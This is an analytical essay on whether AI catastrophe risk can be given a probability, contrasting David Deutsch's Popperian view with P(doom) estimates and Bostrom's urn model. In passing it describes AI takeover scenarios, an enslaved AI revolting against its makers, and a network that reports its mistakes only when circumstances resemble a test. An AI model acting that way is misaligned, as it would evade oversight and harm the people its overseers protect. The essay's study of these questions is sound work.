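# Knowledge-based and probabilistic approaches to catastrophic risk from advanced AI

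## What are the two approaches, and where do they disagree?

Advanced artificial intelligence might wipe out humanity, or leave people alive with no say in their own future. Those who study the possibility disagree about how likely it is, and about whether that question has an answer at all. The *probabilistic approach* treats a danger without a known remedy as a risk, gives it a probability, and manages it alongside other risks. The *knowledge-based approach* comes from the Oxford physicist David Deutsch, who draws on the philosopher Karl Popper. Deutsch holds that catastrophes happen when people lack the knowledge to prevent them, that the remedy is to create explanations faster, and that a probability adds nothing unless it is derived from an explanation.

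In 2026 Evan Hubinger, a senior safety researcher at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance that AI will kill all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. Harford (2026) quotes him in *The problem with P(doom)*, whose title uses the field's term for such estimates, short for "probability of doom". Deutsch responded to such figures in a conversation with the Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker, apparently from late 2023, which Walker published as *David Deutsch & Steven Pinker (First Ever Public Dialogue)*. He said that two people comparing these numbers are arguing about "the content of the other person's brain". He thinks the real probability is unknowable because the event will depend on a vast number of forces that nobody yet knows about. He would rather discuss what would happen if somebody built a computer that did some specific thing.

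Deutsch is not claiming that AI is safe. In the same conversation, he described the disaster he finds most plausible, a revolt by intelligent machines that people have enslaved, though he guessed that people will not make that mistake. He holds some expectations about the future more strongly than others, but he refuses to assign them numerical probabilities.

### The terms

A *catastrophe* is human extinction, or a permanent loss of humanity's control over its future. An engineered plague with no survivors would count, and so would a comfortable world in which AI systems make every important decision and nobody can remove them. A financial crash that erased a trillion pounds would not count. The definition matters because people who quote odds often have different events in mind. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) reports a 2024 survey in which Katja Grace and colleagues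 asked 1,580 AI researchers about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Over half gave it at least a 10% chance. The highest threshold in the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, a forecasting project that Harford describes, is the loss of a tenth of the world's population. That would be the worst disaster in history, but it would not meet the definition here if the more than seven billion survivors could recover.

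*Artificial general intelligence*, or AGI, is an AI able to do any intellectual work a human can, such as drafting a contract, designing a bridge or learning Finnish. Deutsch uses the term more strictly, for a program that creates new explanations, and he regards such a program as a person. He argues that nobody in 1900 who tried to list the knowledge needed to power the year 2000 would have included the properties of uranium, so a machine confined to the ideas on that list would never have invented nuclear power. By this standard he did not think ChatGPT creative, and he told Pinker that he saw no sign of AGI on the horizon. *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* (Alexander, 2026) reports that by October 2026 an OpenAI model had solved Navier–Stokes, a famous open problem about the equations of fluid flow. A system that can do that can also do a great deal of harm, whether or not it is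 a person in Deutsch's sense, so his view of AGI is less reassuring than it sounds.

A *misaligned AI* has aims that differ from those its makers intended. The stock example, which Pinker finds preposterous, is a system that sets out to eliminate cancer and does so by killing everyone who could get it. A *rebellious AI* resists its makers for reasons of its own, as a mistreated person might; Deutsch's slave revolt is the standard case. Tighter control is an obvious precaution against a misaligned AI, but Deutsch thinks it is what would provoke an AI to rebel. He would rather bring AGIs into society as members, and the interview *David Deutsch on AGI, Alignment and Existential Risk* discusses his belief that they will then be no more dangerous than humans.

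Deutsch's central term is the *good explanation*, an account of how something works whose details nobody can change without spoiling it. In *Against Bayesianism*, he gave Walker an example from Jules Verne's *Twenty Thousand Leagues Under the Seas*. Verne wrote around 1870, when no one knew whether Antarctica was land or frozen sea. The argument in the novel is that icebergs come from glaciers, glaciers form on land, and far more icebergs drift near the South Pole than near the North, so there must be a southern continent. Replacing the continent with sea ice would spoil the explanation, because the glaciers would have no land to form on.

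The word "probability" is used for two different things. A *credence* is a person's degree of belief in a claim, on a scale from 0 to 1. Someone who packs an umbrella might have a credence of 0.7 that it will rain. A *physical chance* is a property of a random process, such as the one-in-six chance that a fair die lands on four, and it doesn't depend on what anyone believes.

### Why the makers cannot explain what they build

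Engineers write an ordinary program line by line, and somebody can usually say what each line is for, whereas a modern AI is trained. Its makers start with a neural network, a very long chain of simple arithmetic with billions of adjustable numbers called weights. The weights are random at first, and so is the output. The network is given a passage of text and guesses the next word, which is hidden. A training program measures how far off the guess was, works out whether slightly increasing or decreasing each weight would have brought it closer, and adjusts all the weights accordingly. After repeating this over trillions of words, the network continues text very well, which it could hardly do without having absorbed grammar, many facts and a good deal of reasoning.

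Further training turns a model that continues text into an assistant or an agent. People score its answers, or a program checks whether its code runs or its proof is valid. The training program then adjusts the weights to make high-scoring outputs more likely.

In Deutsch's terms, the makers have a good explanation of this training procedure, which they designed, but no good explanation of the network it produces. They can read every weight without learning why the network behaves as it does, much as a geneticist can read a dog's whole genome without learning why the dog barks. High test scores don't provide the explanation either, because a network that always reports its mistakes would score the same on tests as one that reports them only in circumstances that resemble a test. Interpretability, the research that tries to explain what happens inside a trained network, exists because of this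 problem.

Both approaches can accept that description. They part over what to do with the ignorance it leaves.

### Four questions

The quarrel comes apart into four questions, and people who agree on one often part company on the next.

1. Is the problem of making advanced AI safe soluble in principle?
2. Can people find the solution in time?
3. Until they find it, do numbers for the danger mean anything?
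4. What should people do meanwhile?

Nearly everyone accepts solubility, Deutsch's principle that all problems are solvable, given the right knowledge, unless a solution would violate the laws of nature. Pinker chose it as the epigraph of *Enlightenment Now*. Even Eliezer Yudkowsky, the AI researcher best known for predicting disaster, accepts it. He has written that if people had a textbook from a hundred years in the future, with all the simple ideas that really work, they could probably build an aligned superintelligence (an AI far beyond human ability) in six months.

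One dissenter, commenting on *Yudkowsky on "Don't use p(doom)"*, a post on a forum where many AI safety researchers write, assumes that reliable alignment of a superintelligence is impossible in principle. The commenter concludes that no rate of discovery would help, so the only adequate policy is a permanent worldwide halt, which China and the United States would enforce by treaty. If AGI turns out to be cheap to build, the commenter adds, perhaps no policy will be adequate. This position is coherent, but few of the main figures hold it.

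Proponents of both approaches agree that the problem can be solved, but they disagree about when, about probability estimates, and about what to do in the meantime. Timing matters because a solution can come too late, just as a cure found in sixty years cannot help a patient with six months to live.

### Who stands where

Vaden Masrani, who trained in machine learning, and Ben Chugg, a statistician, defend Deutsch's position and host the podcast *Increments* together. The philosophers Toby Ord and Joe Carlsmith and the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander take the probabilistic approach, and all three publish estimates of the probability of AI catastrophe. Pinker belongs to neither group, and neither do Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025).

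| | Will the solution come in time? | Do numbers mean anything until then? | What to do meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deutsch, Masrani, Chugg | Nobody can foretell it, but they are hopeful | Only where measurements or a good explanation supply them | Create knowledge faster; argue about specific dangers |
| Ord, Carlsmith, Alexander | Quite possibly not | Yes, as rough credences | Compare the risks and reduce the largest |
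| Pinker | Probably, through ordinary engineering | Often, but hardly for AI doom | Build safety into each system and correct harms as they appear |
| Yudkowsky, Soares | Almost certainly not at the present pace | Yes, but they convey little | Stop building |

Masrani and Chugg both refused to stand behind a number when the podcaster Liron Shapira asked for their p(doom) in Shapira (2024), *Is P(doom) Meaningful?*. Chugg said that any figure would be a gut hunch that changed from day to day, and that he would be unwilling to defend it or bet on it. Masrani declined on principle and put AI doom in the same category as the Mayan apocalypse. Both men accept probabilities in some cases. Chugg accepts odds for asteroid impacts because astronomers have counts of asteroids and physical models of their paths, whereas no one has anything comparable for nuclear war or AI. Masrani (2020), *Probabilities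 Without Measurements*, objects to probabilities that are not based on measurements. The Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* describes an estimate of the kind he would allow. In 1662 John Graunt used parish death records to calculate that about 36 of every 100 children born in London died before the age of six, and anyone with the same records could check his calculation.

Shapira found a weakness in Masrani's position. He asked whether the next century would have looked solid on the worst night of the Cuban Missile Crisis, and Masrani said it would not. So Masrani does make graded judgements about catastrophe, and they change with events, but he rejects the step from "less solid" to a number.

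In *The Precipice*, Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from all causes over the next hundred years at one in six, with unaligned AI the largest risk at one in ten. He claims only that the total is the right order of magnitude, and it already allows for humanity's efforts to respond. Carlsmith reached his estimate by splitting an AI takeover into six steps and multiplying their probabilities. Alexander has given figures between one in five and one in three, according to Pinker (2026) in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*. On timing, Alexander argues that the deadline may be close because each generation of AI has been more intelligent than the last and nobody has a convincing reason why progress should stop short of human level. Deutsch thought in 2023 that AGI safety researchers, like starship safety researchers, had no technology yet to study.

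Deutsch told Walker that nobody should use figures like Ord's one in six to set priorities. He made an exception for rocks from the asteroid belt, whose orbits astronomers can calculate. He also said that much of Ord's book consists of good arguments and proposals. The two men could therefore agree on much of a safety programme but disagree about the reasons for it.

Pinker is one exception to the pattern, because he is as optimistic as Deutsch but likes numbers. He told Deutsch that stating a credence is a useful discipline, and that forecasters who put figures on their beliefs beat pundits with big ideas. In *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, Pinker (2026) still values bets on predictions that somebody can verify. He doubts estimates made in "spectacular ignorance", where people are in effect picking figures at random, and he suspects that AI doom is such a case. Robbins (2026), in *Ayn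 Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, quotes him calling Alexander's odds "moods with decimal points". The essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* makes a similar case to governments. This objection is to the quality of the estimates, so better evidence could in principle answer it. No amount of polling or forecasting practice would answer Deutsch's objection, because it concerns what kind of thing can have a probability.

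The difference between two people's estimates of the odds of catastrophe is also a poor predictor of whether they disagree about policy. Alexander and Pinker have argued in public for months, but Robbins observes that both think AI is dangerous and want it regulated, and that neither wants a ban.

Yudkowsky and Soares break the pattern in the opposite way. Yudkowsky dislikes the custom of quoting a p(doom), though the Cosmos Institute puts his own at roughly 95 to 100%. In the thread that *Yudkowsky on "Don't use p(doom)"* reproduces, he complains that people with the same number may have wildly different models of what will happen, that any useful figure has to depend on what people do, and that the number has become a kind of astrological sign. He would rather ask people for the minimum policy they think would prevent extinction, and guess at the odds only after addressing the factual questions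 behind them. Like Deutsch, he wants to argue about how the machines would work. He and Soares believe they can explain why current methods will produce a misaligned superintelligence, and their near-certainty rests on that explanation rather than on a survey or a track record.

So some of the people most committed to arguing from explanation expect opposite outcomes and recommend opposite policies. Yudkowsky and Soares want an international halt until people know how to build advanced AI safely. Deutsch called the philosopher Nick Bostrom's case for developing new technologies more slowly "a recipe for civilisation to be destroyed".

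## Why might more knowledge be the best protection against catastrophe?

Deutsch's case against slowing technology down, in his 2011 book *The Beginning of Infinity*, starts from the principle of solubility. According to this principle, any change to the world, such as clearing a virus from a patient's blood or turning carbon dioxide back into coal, is either against the laws of nature or "achievable, given the right knowledge" (quoted in Eliason's notes on the book, also titled *The Beginning of Infinity*). Deutsch sees no third possibility. If a change broke no law of nature but nobody could ever make it, however much they knew, that permanent failure would be a regularity in nature. Something would have to explain the regularity, and the explanation would amount to a law forbidding the change.

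Deutsch's next step is what he calls the *principle of optimism*, that all evils are due to insufficient knowledge. No law of nature made smallpox impossible to stop, so its victims died because nobody yet knew how to stop it. The name is a little misleading, because the principle isn't a forecast. In *The Bright Side*, an extract from the book, Deutsch calls optimism "a way of explaining failure, not prophesying success".

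If ignorance lets catastrophes happen, people should learn faster, and Deutsch thinks they should above all pursue fundamental knowledge. He told Walker that it is more likely than research on one particular danger to protect people from dangers they don't yet know about. A vaccine against one strain of flu works against that strain, while the discovery that microbes cause disease helped doctors fight cholera and, a century later, AIDS, which no nineteenth-century doctor had heard of.

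### Which knowledge is missing?

The physics is hard to fault, but the argument also needs people to be capable of acquiring the right knowledge. The astrophysicist Martin Rees suspects that some truths are as far beyond human brains as quantum mechanics is beyond an ape's. Deutsch replies in *David Deutsch*, a podcast interview with Patel, that a brain is a universal computer, so it can in principle run any program that another thinker can. Only speed and memory limit it, and people can add more of both. That may well be right, but speed is still a limit, and it matters a great deal when the knowledge is needed by a deadline.

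Another weakness of the principle of optimism is that, even if it is true of every evil, it doesn't identify which kind of knowledge to speed up. Deutsch's "knowledge" includes moral and political knowledge. Engineers at a weapons plant know how to dismantle a nuclear warhead, but nobody knows how to get rival governments to dismantle all of theirs together. That can fairly be called a lack of knowledge, but another decade of progress in physics won't fix it and might make warheads cheaper.

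Rees and Deutsch debated the future of the Enlightenment in London in October 2015. According to organism.earth's *Optimism, Knowledge, and the Future of Enlightenment* (2015), Deutsch argued that all problems stem from a lack of knowledge, while Rees was optimistic about technology and pessimistic about politics. Rees developed the same theme in a separate talk at the Royal Society of Arts, where he argued that existing science is enough to make the world sustainable this century and that the obstacles are political and social. If he is right, problems can persist even when we have the scientific knowledge to solve them.

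Rees also thinks the main danger now comes from people rather than nature. *Sunday Times interview Martin Rees*, from CSER, the Cambridge centre for existential risk he co-founded, describes him as fairly relaxed about asteroid strikes, which astronomers know to be very unlikely. He worries about human ingenuity, which he thinks could leave the planet lifeless within the lifetimes of today's young people.

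Climate policy illustrates the difference. In *Some Thoughts on 2050 and Beyond* (2021), Rees endorses the argument that anyone who cares about people living in the twenty-second century should pay an insurance premium now against the worst cases. Deutsch told Horgan, in *The Infinite Optimism of Physicist David Deutsch*, that geoengineering should come first, reducing the effects of climate on people second, and cutting carbon dioxide emissions third. Rees wants protection in case a remedy doesn't arrive, while Deutsch would ​put the effort into developing one.

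### Soluble, but by when?

Deutsch writes that when people try to improve things and fail, it is always because they "did not know enough, in time". He thereby concedes that knowledge can come too late. He includes the same time limit in his claim about physics, which is that for any evil, either the laws of nature forbid removing it in a given time with the resources available, or there is a way to remove it in that time.

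When a Londoner died of blood poisoning in 1720, no law of nature prevented a cure. The mould that makes penicillin already existed, and so did jars and broth to grow it in. But nobody could have worked out in a week what Alexander Fleming discovered by accident in 1928 and others needed more than a decade to turn into a drug.

Deutsch's favourite illustration of optimism is an old story about a prisoner whom a king has condemned to death. The prisoner wins a year's reprieve by promising to teach the king's horse to talk. In that year the king might die, or the prisoner might escape, or think of something the king would like even more than a talking horse. Deutsch says each possibility may be unlikely, but only one has to happen. If there were twenty such possibilities, each with an independent one-in-twenty chance, the prisoner would have about a 64% chance of living.

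The first thing the prisoner in the story does is buy time, and only someone facing immediate execution would accept the bargain. A person in no danger would be mad to stake their life on a horse. The comparison therefore depends on whether humanity is already in mortal danger. Deutsch thinks it is, in the sense that the next large asteroid to hit the Earth is already on its way and only knowledge can stop it. If so, it matters how soon the danger will arrive.

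Deutsch also warns against confusing a hard problem with one that people are unlikely to solve. Kennedy committed the United States to a Moon landing within the decade when parts of the rocket needed alloys that nobody had invented. Rational people expected it to succeed, and Deutsch says they did so without judging its probability. He may be right, but if the landing had slipped to 1973, the Americans would have lost some prestige and tried again, whereas people who find the answer to a catastrophe too late don't get a second attempt.

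### What can dead civilisations show?

Deutsch's view has some historical support. He told Walker that at least six or eight human species could create explanations, because making a campfire requires it, and that all but one are extinct. Every civilisation before the present one has also fallen, the longest-lived after perhaps 4,000 years. He says a little more knowledge of hygiene, farming or irrigation would have saved them, and that no civilisation has ever died from creating too much scientific knowledge.

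That last claim is true, but it is weak evidence because earlier civilisations lacked the technology that creates the risk. Deutsch himself describes almost all of them as static, meaning that they created hardly any new knowledge, and none had a laboratory that could build a virus. Only the current civilisation has run the risk for long, and it has had nuclear weapons only since 1945 and tools for redesigning microbes for less time than that.

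Another problem with the historical record is that only surviving civilisations can consult it. Imagine 1,000 planets whose inhabitants all reach the present level of technology. Whether new inventions wipe out ten of the planets or 900, historians on the surviving planets will find no fatal invention in their past, so they can't tell from the record which case they are in. Some philosophers reply that being alive at all is evidence that survival was likely, but others disagree. Smaller disasters don't raise this difficulty, because an invention that killed a third of humanity would have left plenty of historians to write about it. No invention has been that deadly, which is mildly reassuring about the inventions people have made so far, but it is little evidence about AI far beyond human ability, which would be new.

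The historical record consists mostly of recoverable losses, so it is a poor guide to unrecoverable ones. The fall of Rome, for example, was not a catastrophe in the sense used here, because civilisation continued in Constantinople and China and eventually recovered in Italy.

Easter Island shows how hard it is to tell whether a society failed because it had too little knowledge or because of the harm its knowledge let it do. Times Higher Education's review of David Deutsch's *The Beginning of Infinity* describes two explanations of what happened there. David Attenborough thought the islanders' civilisation failed because they destroyed the environment that sustained it. Jacob Bronowski, whom Deutsch prefers, saw a society that was unable to change. Both could be correct. If Attenborough is right about the damage, the islanders had tools good enough to ruin the island before they knew how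 to live on a ruined one. Their collapse would then be due both to too little knowledge, as Deutsch says, and to the order in which they acquired it.

Deutsch offers the historical record mainly to people who like reasoning from frequencies, and says that even by their standard, discoveries should come faster. His own reason is an explanation, that knowledge makes people more resilient. The best-known challenge to that explanation is Nick Bostrom's analogy between inventing technologies and drawing balls from an urn, which may contain a ball that destroys the civilization that draws it.

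### Bostrom's urn

Nick Bostrom, who published the *vulnerable world hypothesis* in 2019, compares invention to drawing balls from a giant urn. A white ball is a beneficial technology, and a black ball is one that "by default destroys the civilization that invents it" (quoted in *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*). People have drawn many balls and no black ones so far, but they keep drawing and cannot put any back.

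The main thought experiment in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* by Bostrom is called "easy nukes". An atomic bomb needs enriched uranium or plutonium, which only a large industrial effort can produce. This was good luck, and physicists could not have known it in the early 1930s. Suppose instead that anyone could set off a nuclear explosion by running a current through some metal between two sheets of glass. A few people in every million would want to destroy a city, and no police force could stop all of them.

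The hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what Bostrom calls its semi-anarchic default condition. In this condition, the world has little ability to prevent crimes before they happen or to make states cooperate, and people have a wide range of motives. The death of 15% of the world's population would be enough to count as devastation, which is a lower threshold than the one used here for a catastrophe.

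Deutsch calls the remedy a recipe for totalitarianism. But a commenter on *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* points out that Bostrom considers mass surveillance necessary only if a certain kind of black ball exists, such as a biological weapon that could kill billions after a single malicious use. Bostrom adds that the strength of the case for surveillance and global governance is roughly proportional to the probability of the hypothesis. Deutsch, however, doesn't think the hypothesis has a probability.

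Deutsch replies to Bostrom's urn that each white ball drawn reduces the number of black ones, whereas Bostrom's picture implies that the black balls stay unchanged and every draw brings disaster closer. For example, a good enough system of rapid vaccination would turn many engineered plagues from a threat to civilisation into an expensive nuisance. Deutsch told Patel that people have become safer throughout the history of civilisation, and that a ten-kilometre asteroid, which would once have wiped out humanity, would now just mean higher taxes.

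Patel put to Deutsch the economist Tyler Cowen's objection that destroying things is much cheaper than building them and keeps getting cheaper, and asked what happens when a bomb costs $60,000. Deutsch replied that he saw no reason why people who are solving problems should stop solving them. When Walker raised Bostrom's hypothesis, Deutsch answered more directly that a few people may work on destruction, but a great many can work on countermeasures. Having more defenders helps, but they have to cover every target, while an attacker needs only one gap. Beneficial technologies can also enable destructive ones: the machines that print DNA for vaccine researchers will print it for attackers. Deutsch admits that his reply is not a law of nature and that the next technology could be the catastrophic one, though he thinks every argument predicting this is fallacious.

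If it isn't a law of nature, it is a matter of how much.

### The urn with numbers in it

Others have tried to use the urn to calculate risk. *A toy model for technological existential risk* treats the danger from new technology over the next century as the chance of drawing a black ball, and *Drawing blanks and winning* (Engler and Fischer, 2024) addresses how to measure the risk. A much simpler version is enough to show where the disagreement lies.

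The urn holds 100 balls, one of them black, and we draw them all in random order. If white balls do nothing to black ones, disaster is certain. If Deutsch is right, white balls drawn earlier can disarm the black one, and we assume each has a 5% chance of doing so. Disaster is still certain if the black ball comes out first. If it comes out eleventh, the chance that all ten earlier white balls failed to disarm it is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. If it comes out last, the chance of disaster is under 1%. Averaged over all 100 positions, the chance is about 20%.

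So under Deutsch's reply, the chance of disaster can fall from certainty to one in five, which is a huge improvement but still a terrible risk. The result is also sensitive to the assumptions. If the 5% is cut to 1%, the chance of disaster rises to 63%. If the 5% stays the same but there are five black balls, each of which must be disarmed separately, it rises to 68%.

In this calculation, the risk would be 20% whether people emptied the urn in a decade or a millennium. Deutsch's reply to Bostrom is therefore a reason not to fear drawing, but it isn't yet a reason to hurry. Speed matters only if some events depend on how much time has passed rather than on how many balls people have drawn.

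Disarming the black ball might depend on how much time passes rather than how many balls are drawn, because legislators take years to pass laws and engineers learn how machines fail by watching them for a long time. If the 5% chance of disarming it comes with each year instead of each ball, drawing slowly is safer. But dangers can also depend on time. A natural disaster could strike in any year until people know enough to prevent it, and then drawing quickly is safer. Or careless rivals might be drawing from their own urn, so that the black ball turns up in some random year of the coming century whatever careful people do. The careful people's best hope is to have drawn as many white balls as possible by then.

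| Chance of disaster | One ball every two years | One a year | Two a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each white ball has a 5% chance of disarming | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Each year has a 5% chance of disarming | 10% | 20% | 36% |
| Each white ball has a 5% chance of disarming; nature adds a 1% risk every year | 89% | 71% | 52% |
| Each white ball has a 5% chance of disarming; rivals set the date of the black ball | 36% | 20% | 10% |

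Bostrom's advice is right in the second row and Deutsch's in the last two.

The 1% in the third row is far too high for nature, and I chose it only to make the effect visible.

 

A realistic figure is much lower. When disarming depends on time rather than on the number of balls drawn, as in the second row, doubling the pace from one ball a year to two is worthwhile only if the outside danger exceeds roughly one in 200 a year. Eliason also copied out the figure in Deutsch's book for a large asteroid impact, which is one in 250,000 a year, more than a thousand times too small. Deutsch's extinct human species don't support the argument either. If each lasted even 10,000 years, which is surely an underestimate, the yearly danger to it was about one in 10,000.

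The case for hurrying is stronger when the danger comes from human enemies. Deutsch told Horgan that his greatest worry was weapons of mass destruction in the hands of people with evil ideologies. But he told Patel that people couldn't end civilisation with existing weapons even if they tried, so for the yearly danger to be large, he must mean weapons that nobody has invented yet, as in the last row of the table. He remarked to Walker that the "bad guys" face none of the restrictions that hold back honest researchers. If that is so, a slowdown that binds only the careful is the worst policy in the table. This objection doesn't apply to a slowdown that binds everyone, which is why Bostrom cares so much about global governance.

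The order of drawing can matter more than the speed. Suppose each white ball has a 5% chance of disarming the black ball, and people can tell that the black ball is one of ten suspicious-looking ones. If they leave those ten until last, the risk of disaster falls from 20% to less than 1%. If they draw those ten first, perhaps because they look the most profitable, the risk rises to 80%. Bostrom has long recommended something like the first policy, speeding up protective technologies and holding back dangerous ones, which he calls *differential technological development*.

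Deutsch accepts more of this than his rhetoric suggests. Patel asked him about gain-of-function research, in which biologists make a pathogen more dangerous to study it. Deutsch said it might be reasonable to learn how to make laboratories more secure before doing the experiments, and he called deciding what to discover first a scheduling problem. He agreed that halting the research until laboratories met some standard would be reasonable in principle, but he suspected that in practice the halt would be unnecessary and the standard wrong.

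Separating beneficial research from research that looks dangerous is harder with AI. Some of the knowledge that would make a powerful AI safe may come only from building and studying powerful AIs. In that case, the discoveries people most need would come from the research that looks dangerous.

Deutsch and Bostrom therefore disagree about quantities: how much protection each discovery brings, how much of that protection can come only with time, how dangerous each year of delay is, and how well people can recognise a black ball before they draw it. Deutsch would refuse to put numbers on most of these, because they depend on discoveries that nobody has made. But faster progress is safer only for some values of these quantities, so he is still relying on assumptions about their rough size.

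## Can the effects of future discoveries be predicted?

Deutsch's refusal to put numbers on anything that depends on future discoveries goes back to Karl Popper, who was arguing against Marx. Marx thought that history had laws, which would carry societies from feudalism through capitalism to communism. Popper called any doctrine of this kind *historicism*. He had been attacking it since the 1930s, but only in the 1957 preface to *The Poverty of Historicism* did he announce that he had refuted it. *Can we predict the future course of history?* sets out his argument, which has five steps:

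1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. Nobody can predict, by rational or scientific methods, how scientific knowledge will grow.
3. So nobody can predict the course of history.
4. So there can be no science of history that makes forecasts as physics does.
5. So historicists are attempting something impossible.

The argument depends mostly on its second step. Popper's reason for it is that "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow". If a chemist could say on Monday what Friday's experiment would reveal, she would already have made the discovery. Popper found this convincing but admitted that it wasn't a proof. He later offered a formal proof that no scientist or calculating machine can predict its own future results. This limit doesn't apply to predicting what other people will learn. In 1944 the physicists at Los Alamos could have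 forecast much of what newspaper readers would learn the following August, though they couldn't have forecast their own next discovery.

*Popper's Argument against Spengler's "Historicism"* (McDonough, 2021) illustrates the third step with Thomas Malthus, who expected population to outrun the food supply and cause mass starvation. Malthus reasoned from the best knowledge of his day but could not have known what farmers would learn after his death. The paper's other example is Marx. By publishing an account of what would destroy capitalism, Marx told capitalists what they needed to fix and so helped prevent the outcome he forecast.

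Popper accepted conditional forecasts about society, such as an economist's estimate of what a particular tax cut would do to growth over the next year. He also accepted that astronomers can predict eclipses unconditionally. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, he thought that this was possible only because the solar system is isolated, stable and repetitive, and that modern society has none of these properties.

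### Energy in 1900, and the orbit of Mars

Deutsch distinguishes a *prediction*, which follows from a good explanation, from a *prophecy*, which is a claim to know something that depends on discoveries nobody has made yet.

His standard example is someone in 1900 trying to forecast the next century's energy supply, who would have left out nuclear power because radioactivity was a new discovery and nobody knew how to get useful energy from it. Deutsch told Walker that even a magical tip-off would not have rescued the forecast. Someone who somehow learned that nuclear power was coming might have concluded that people would burn much less coal and oil after 1950, and that carbon dioxide would therefore not build up in the atmosphere. That would have been wrong too, because of an environmental movement that turned people against nuclear power. (The cost of reactors also had a lot to do with it,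 but nobody in 1900 could have foreseen that either.)

Popper's five steps don't mention probability. Deutsch added it, which makes the argument relevant to estimates of AI risk. In *The Unknowable Future*, Zender quotes him as writing that no good explanation can predict even "the probability of an outcome" that new knowledge will significantly affect. *David Deutsch on How to Think About the Future*, a summary of one of his lectures, reports him as saying that the very concept of probability is invalid here. In a passage that Eliason copied into *The Beginning of Infinity by David Deutsch*, he contrasts the future of civilisation with Russian roulette. The player knows every possible outcome and the chance of each, whereas nobody can list the possible outcomes for civilisation.

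The contrast is real, but the inability to list outcomes can't be the whole problem. An insurer can't list every way a house might burn down, and doesn't need to, because "fire" and "no fire" cover all of them. The insurer can estimate the probability of fire from records of thousands of other houses. Whether a probability means anything without such records is a separate question, and Popper's argument doesn't settle it.

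Deutsch's examples also blur the line between prediction and prophecy. He told Walker that astronomers can predict the orbit of Mars only if nobody moves the planet, and that people might one day learn how to move it and want to. He still counts the orbit as predictable, because moving Mars would take extreme changes in the human condition. The atmosphere is different, because people are already changing it. So before he accepts a forecast, he sensibly judges how easily a discovery could upset it, as a careful forecaster of AI also tries to do.

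### Forecasts that survive the argument

David Gordon objects in *Popper and the Course of History* (Mises Wire) that Popper's second step is true only by definition. If "future knowledge" means whatever nobody knows yet, then nobody knows it. Similarly, a teacher could truthfully tell a class that they can't know the answers to the questions they don't know the answers to, but this wouldn't show that the exam contains any such questions. To reach a conclusion about history, Popper also needs the claim that people will keep making important discoveries that nobody expected. Almost everyone, including Gordon, thinks this is likely, but it is itself a forecast about the growth of knowledge, so anyone who uses Popper's argument has already accepted one such forecast.

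The argument rules out knowing the content of a discovery before anyone makes it, but people can still sometimes foresee that a discovery is coming. Gordon mentions people who predicted television at the start of the twentieth century without knowing how to build a set. They knew what the device would do and had no reason to think it impossible. Many people have predicted flying cars on similar grounds, so such predictions are unreliable.

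People can also forecast how fast a measured ability will improve without knowing which discoveries will improve it. In 1975 Gordon Moore, a co-founder of Intel, forecast that the number of components on a chip would double about every two years. Intel's first microprocessor, from 1971, had about 2,300 transistors. Doubling that every two years for fifty years gives 77 billion, and one of Apple's laptop chips in 2021 had 57 billion. To make such chips, engineers had to learn how to print circuits with ultraviolet light from droplets of tin vaporised by a laser, using a machine that nobody could have described in 1975.

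Popper's answer to this was that a trend is not a law. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, his reason was that a trend depends on the conditions that produced it, and can stop or reverse when they change. Airliners went from about 100 miles an hour in the 1920s to nearly 600 by 1960 and, apart from Concorde, have got no faster since. Someone extrapolating trends in 1960 could not have told from the trends alone that chips would keep improving for decades and airliners would stop getting faster. An engineer could have made a better prediction, because drag rises steeply near the speed of sound, while transistors could still be made much smaller. A trend is therefore better evidence about the future when someone can explain why it should continue, which gives some support to Deutsch's view, but an unexplained trend is still some evidence.

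The third kind of forecast is about what a technology will do if somebody builds it. In 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugee physicists in Birmingham, concluded that a bomb made from a few kilograms of uranium-235 would explode with the force of at least a thousand tons of dynamite, and that its radiation would go on killing people after the blast. At the time nobody had separated more than a trace of the material. Frisch and Peierls badly underestimated how much uranium a bomb needs, but they were right about the destruction and the radiation.

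Nobody could have foreseen nuclear energy in 1900, but by 1940, five years before the first bomb, physicists could calculate its effects. Much of the disagreement over AI is about which of those dates the present resembles. Deutsch implied it was near 1900 when he said in 2023 that safety researchers had no technology to study. People who expect catastrophe put it near 1940, but they have less basis for prediction than Frisch and Peierls, who had a theory of the explosion before there was a bomb. Today's AI companies have working systems without a good explanation of what goes on inside them, so they can test what a system does now but can't calculate what a much more powerful one would do.

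### If nobody can foresee the remedy

Popper's argument applies to optimistic forecasts as much as to pessimistic ones. If nobody can foresee discoveries, nobody can foresee the one that will make advanced AI safe. A forecaster in 1900 who omitted nuclear power from future energy sources would also have omitted nuclear weapons from future dangers.

Deutsch sometimes writes as if ignorance of the future makes forecasts err in one direction. Zender quotes his claim that trying to know the unknowable "creates a bias towards pessimism". The reasoning is that people can foresee problems with the knowledge they already have, but can't foresee the solutions. That is often true of old problems, but the new problems that discoveries bring are just as hard to foresee as the solutions. Deutsch also told Walker that people who speculated about the future in the nineteenth century were more likely to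 overestimate progress than to underestimate it. If the direction of the error depends on the intellectual fashion of the century, nobody should revise a forecast of AI catastrophe downwards merely because it is a forecast.

Deutsch offers optimism as an explanation of failure, not as a forecast of success. Deutsch (2007) answers the title question of *About Whether Solutions in General Are Possible* with "They always are", meaning only that solutions are possible. When Walker pointed out that *The Beginning of Infinity* seems to promise an end to death from ageing within a few lifetimes, Deutsch replied that if he had said it would happen by a certain time, that was a prophecy and a mistake. He was entitled only to *expect* it, as a conjecture, because nothing known in biology makes ageing unavoidable.

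So Deutsch does not forecast success while forbidding others to forecast failure, but his argument may not help someone who has to decide now. In his story of the prisoner and the talking horse, Deutsch says that the prisoner can't know today the idea that might save him, and so mustn't plan as though it will never exist. But the prisoner still needs a plan, and he mustn't assume that the idea will exist either.

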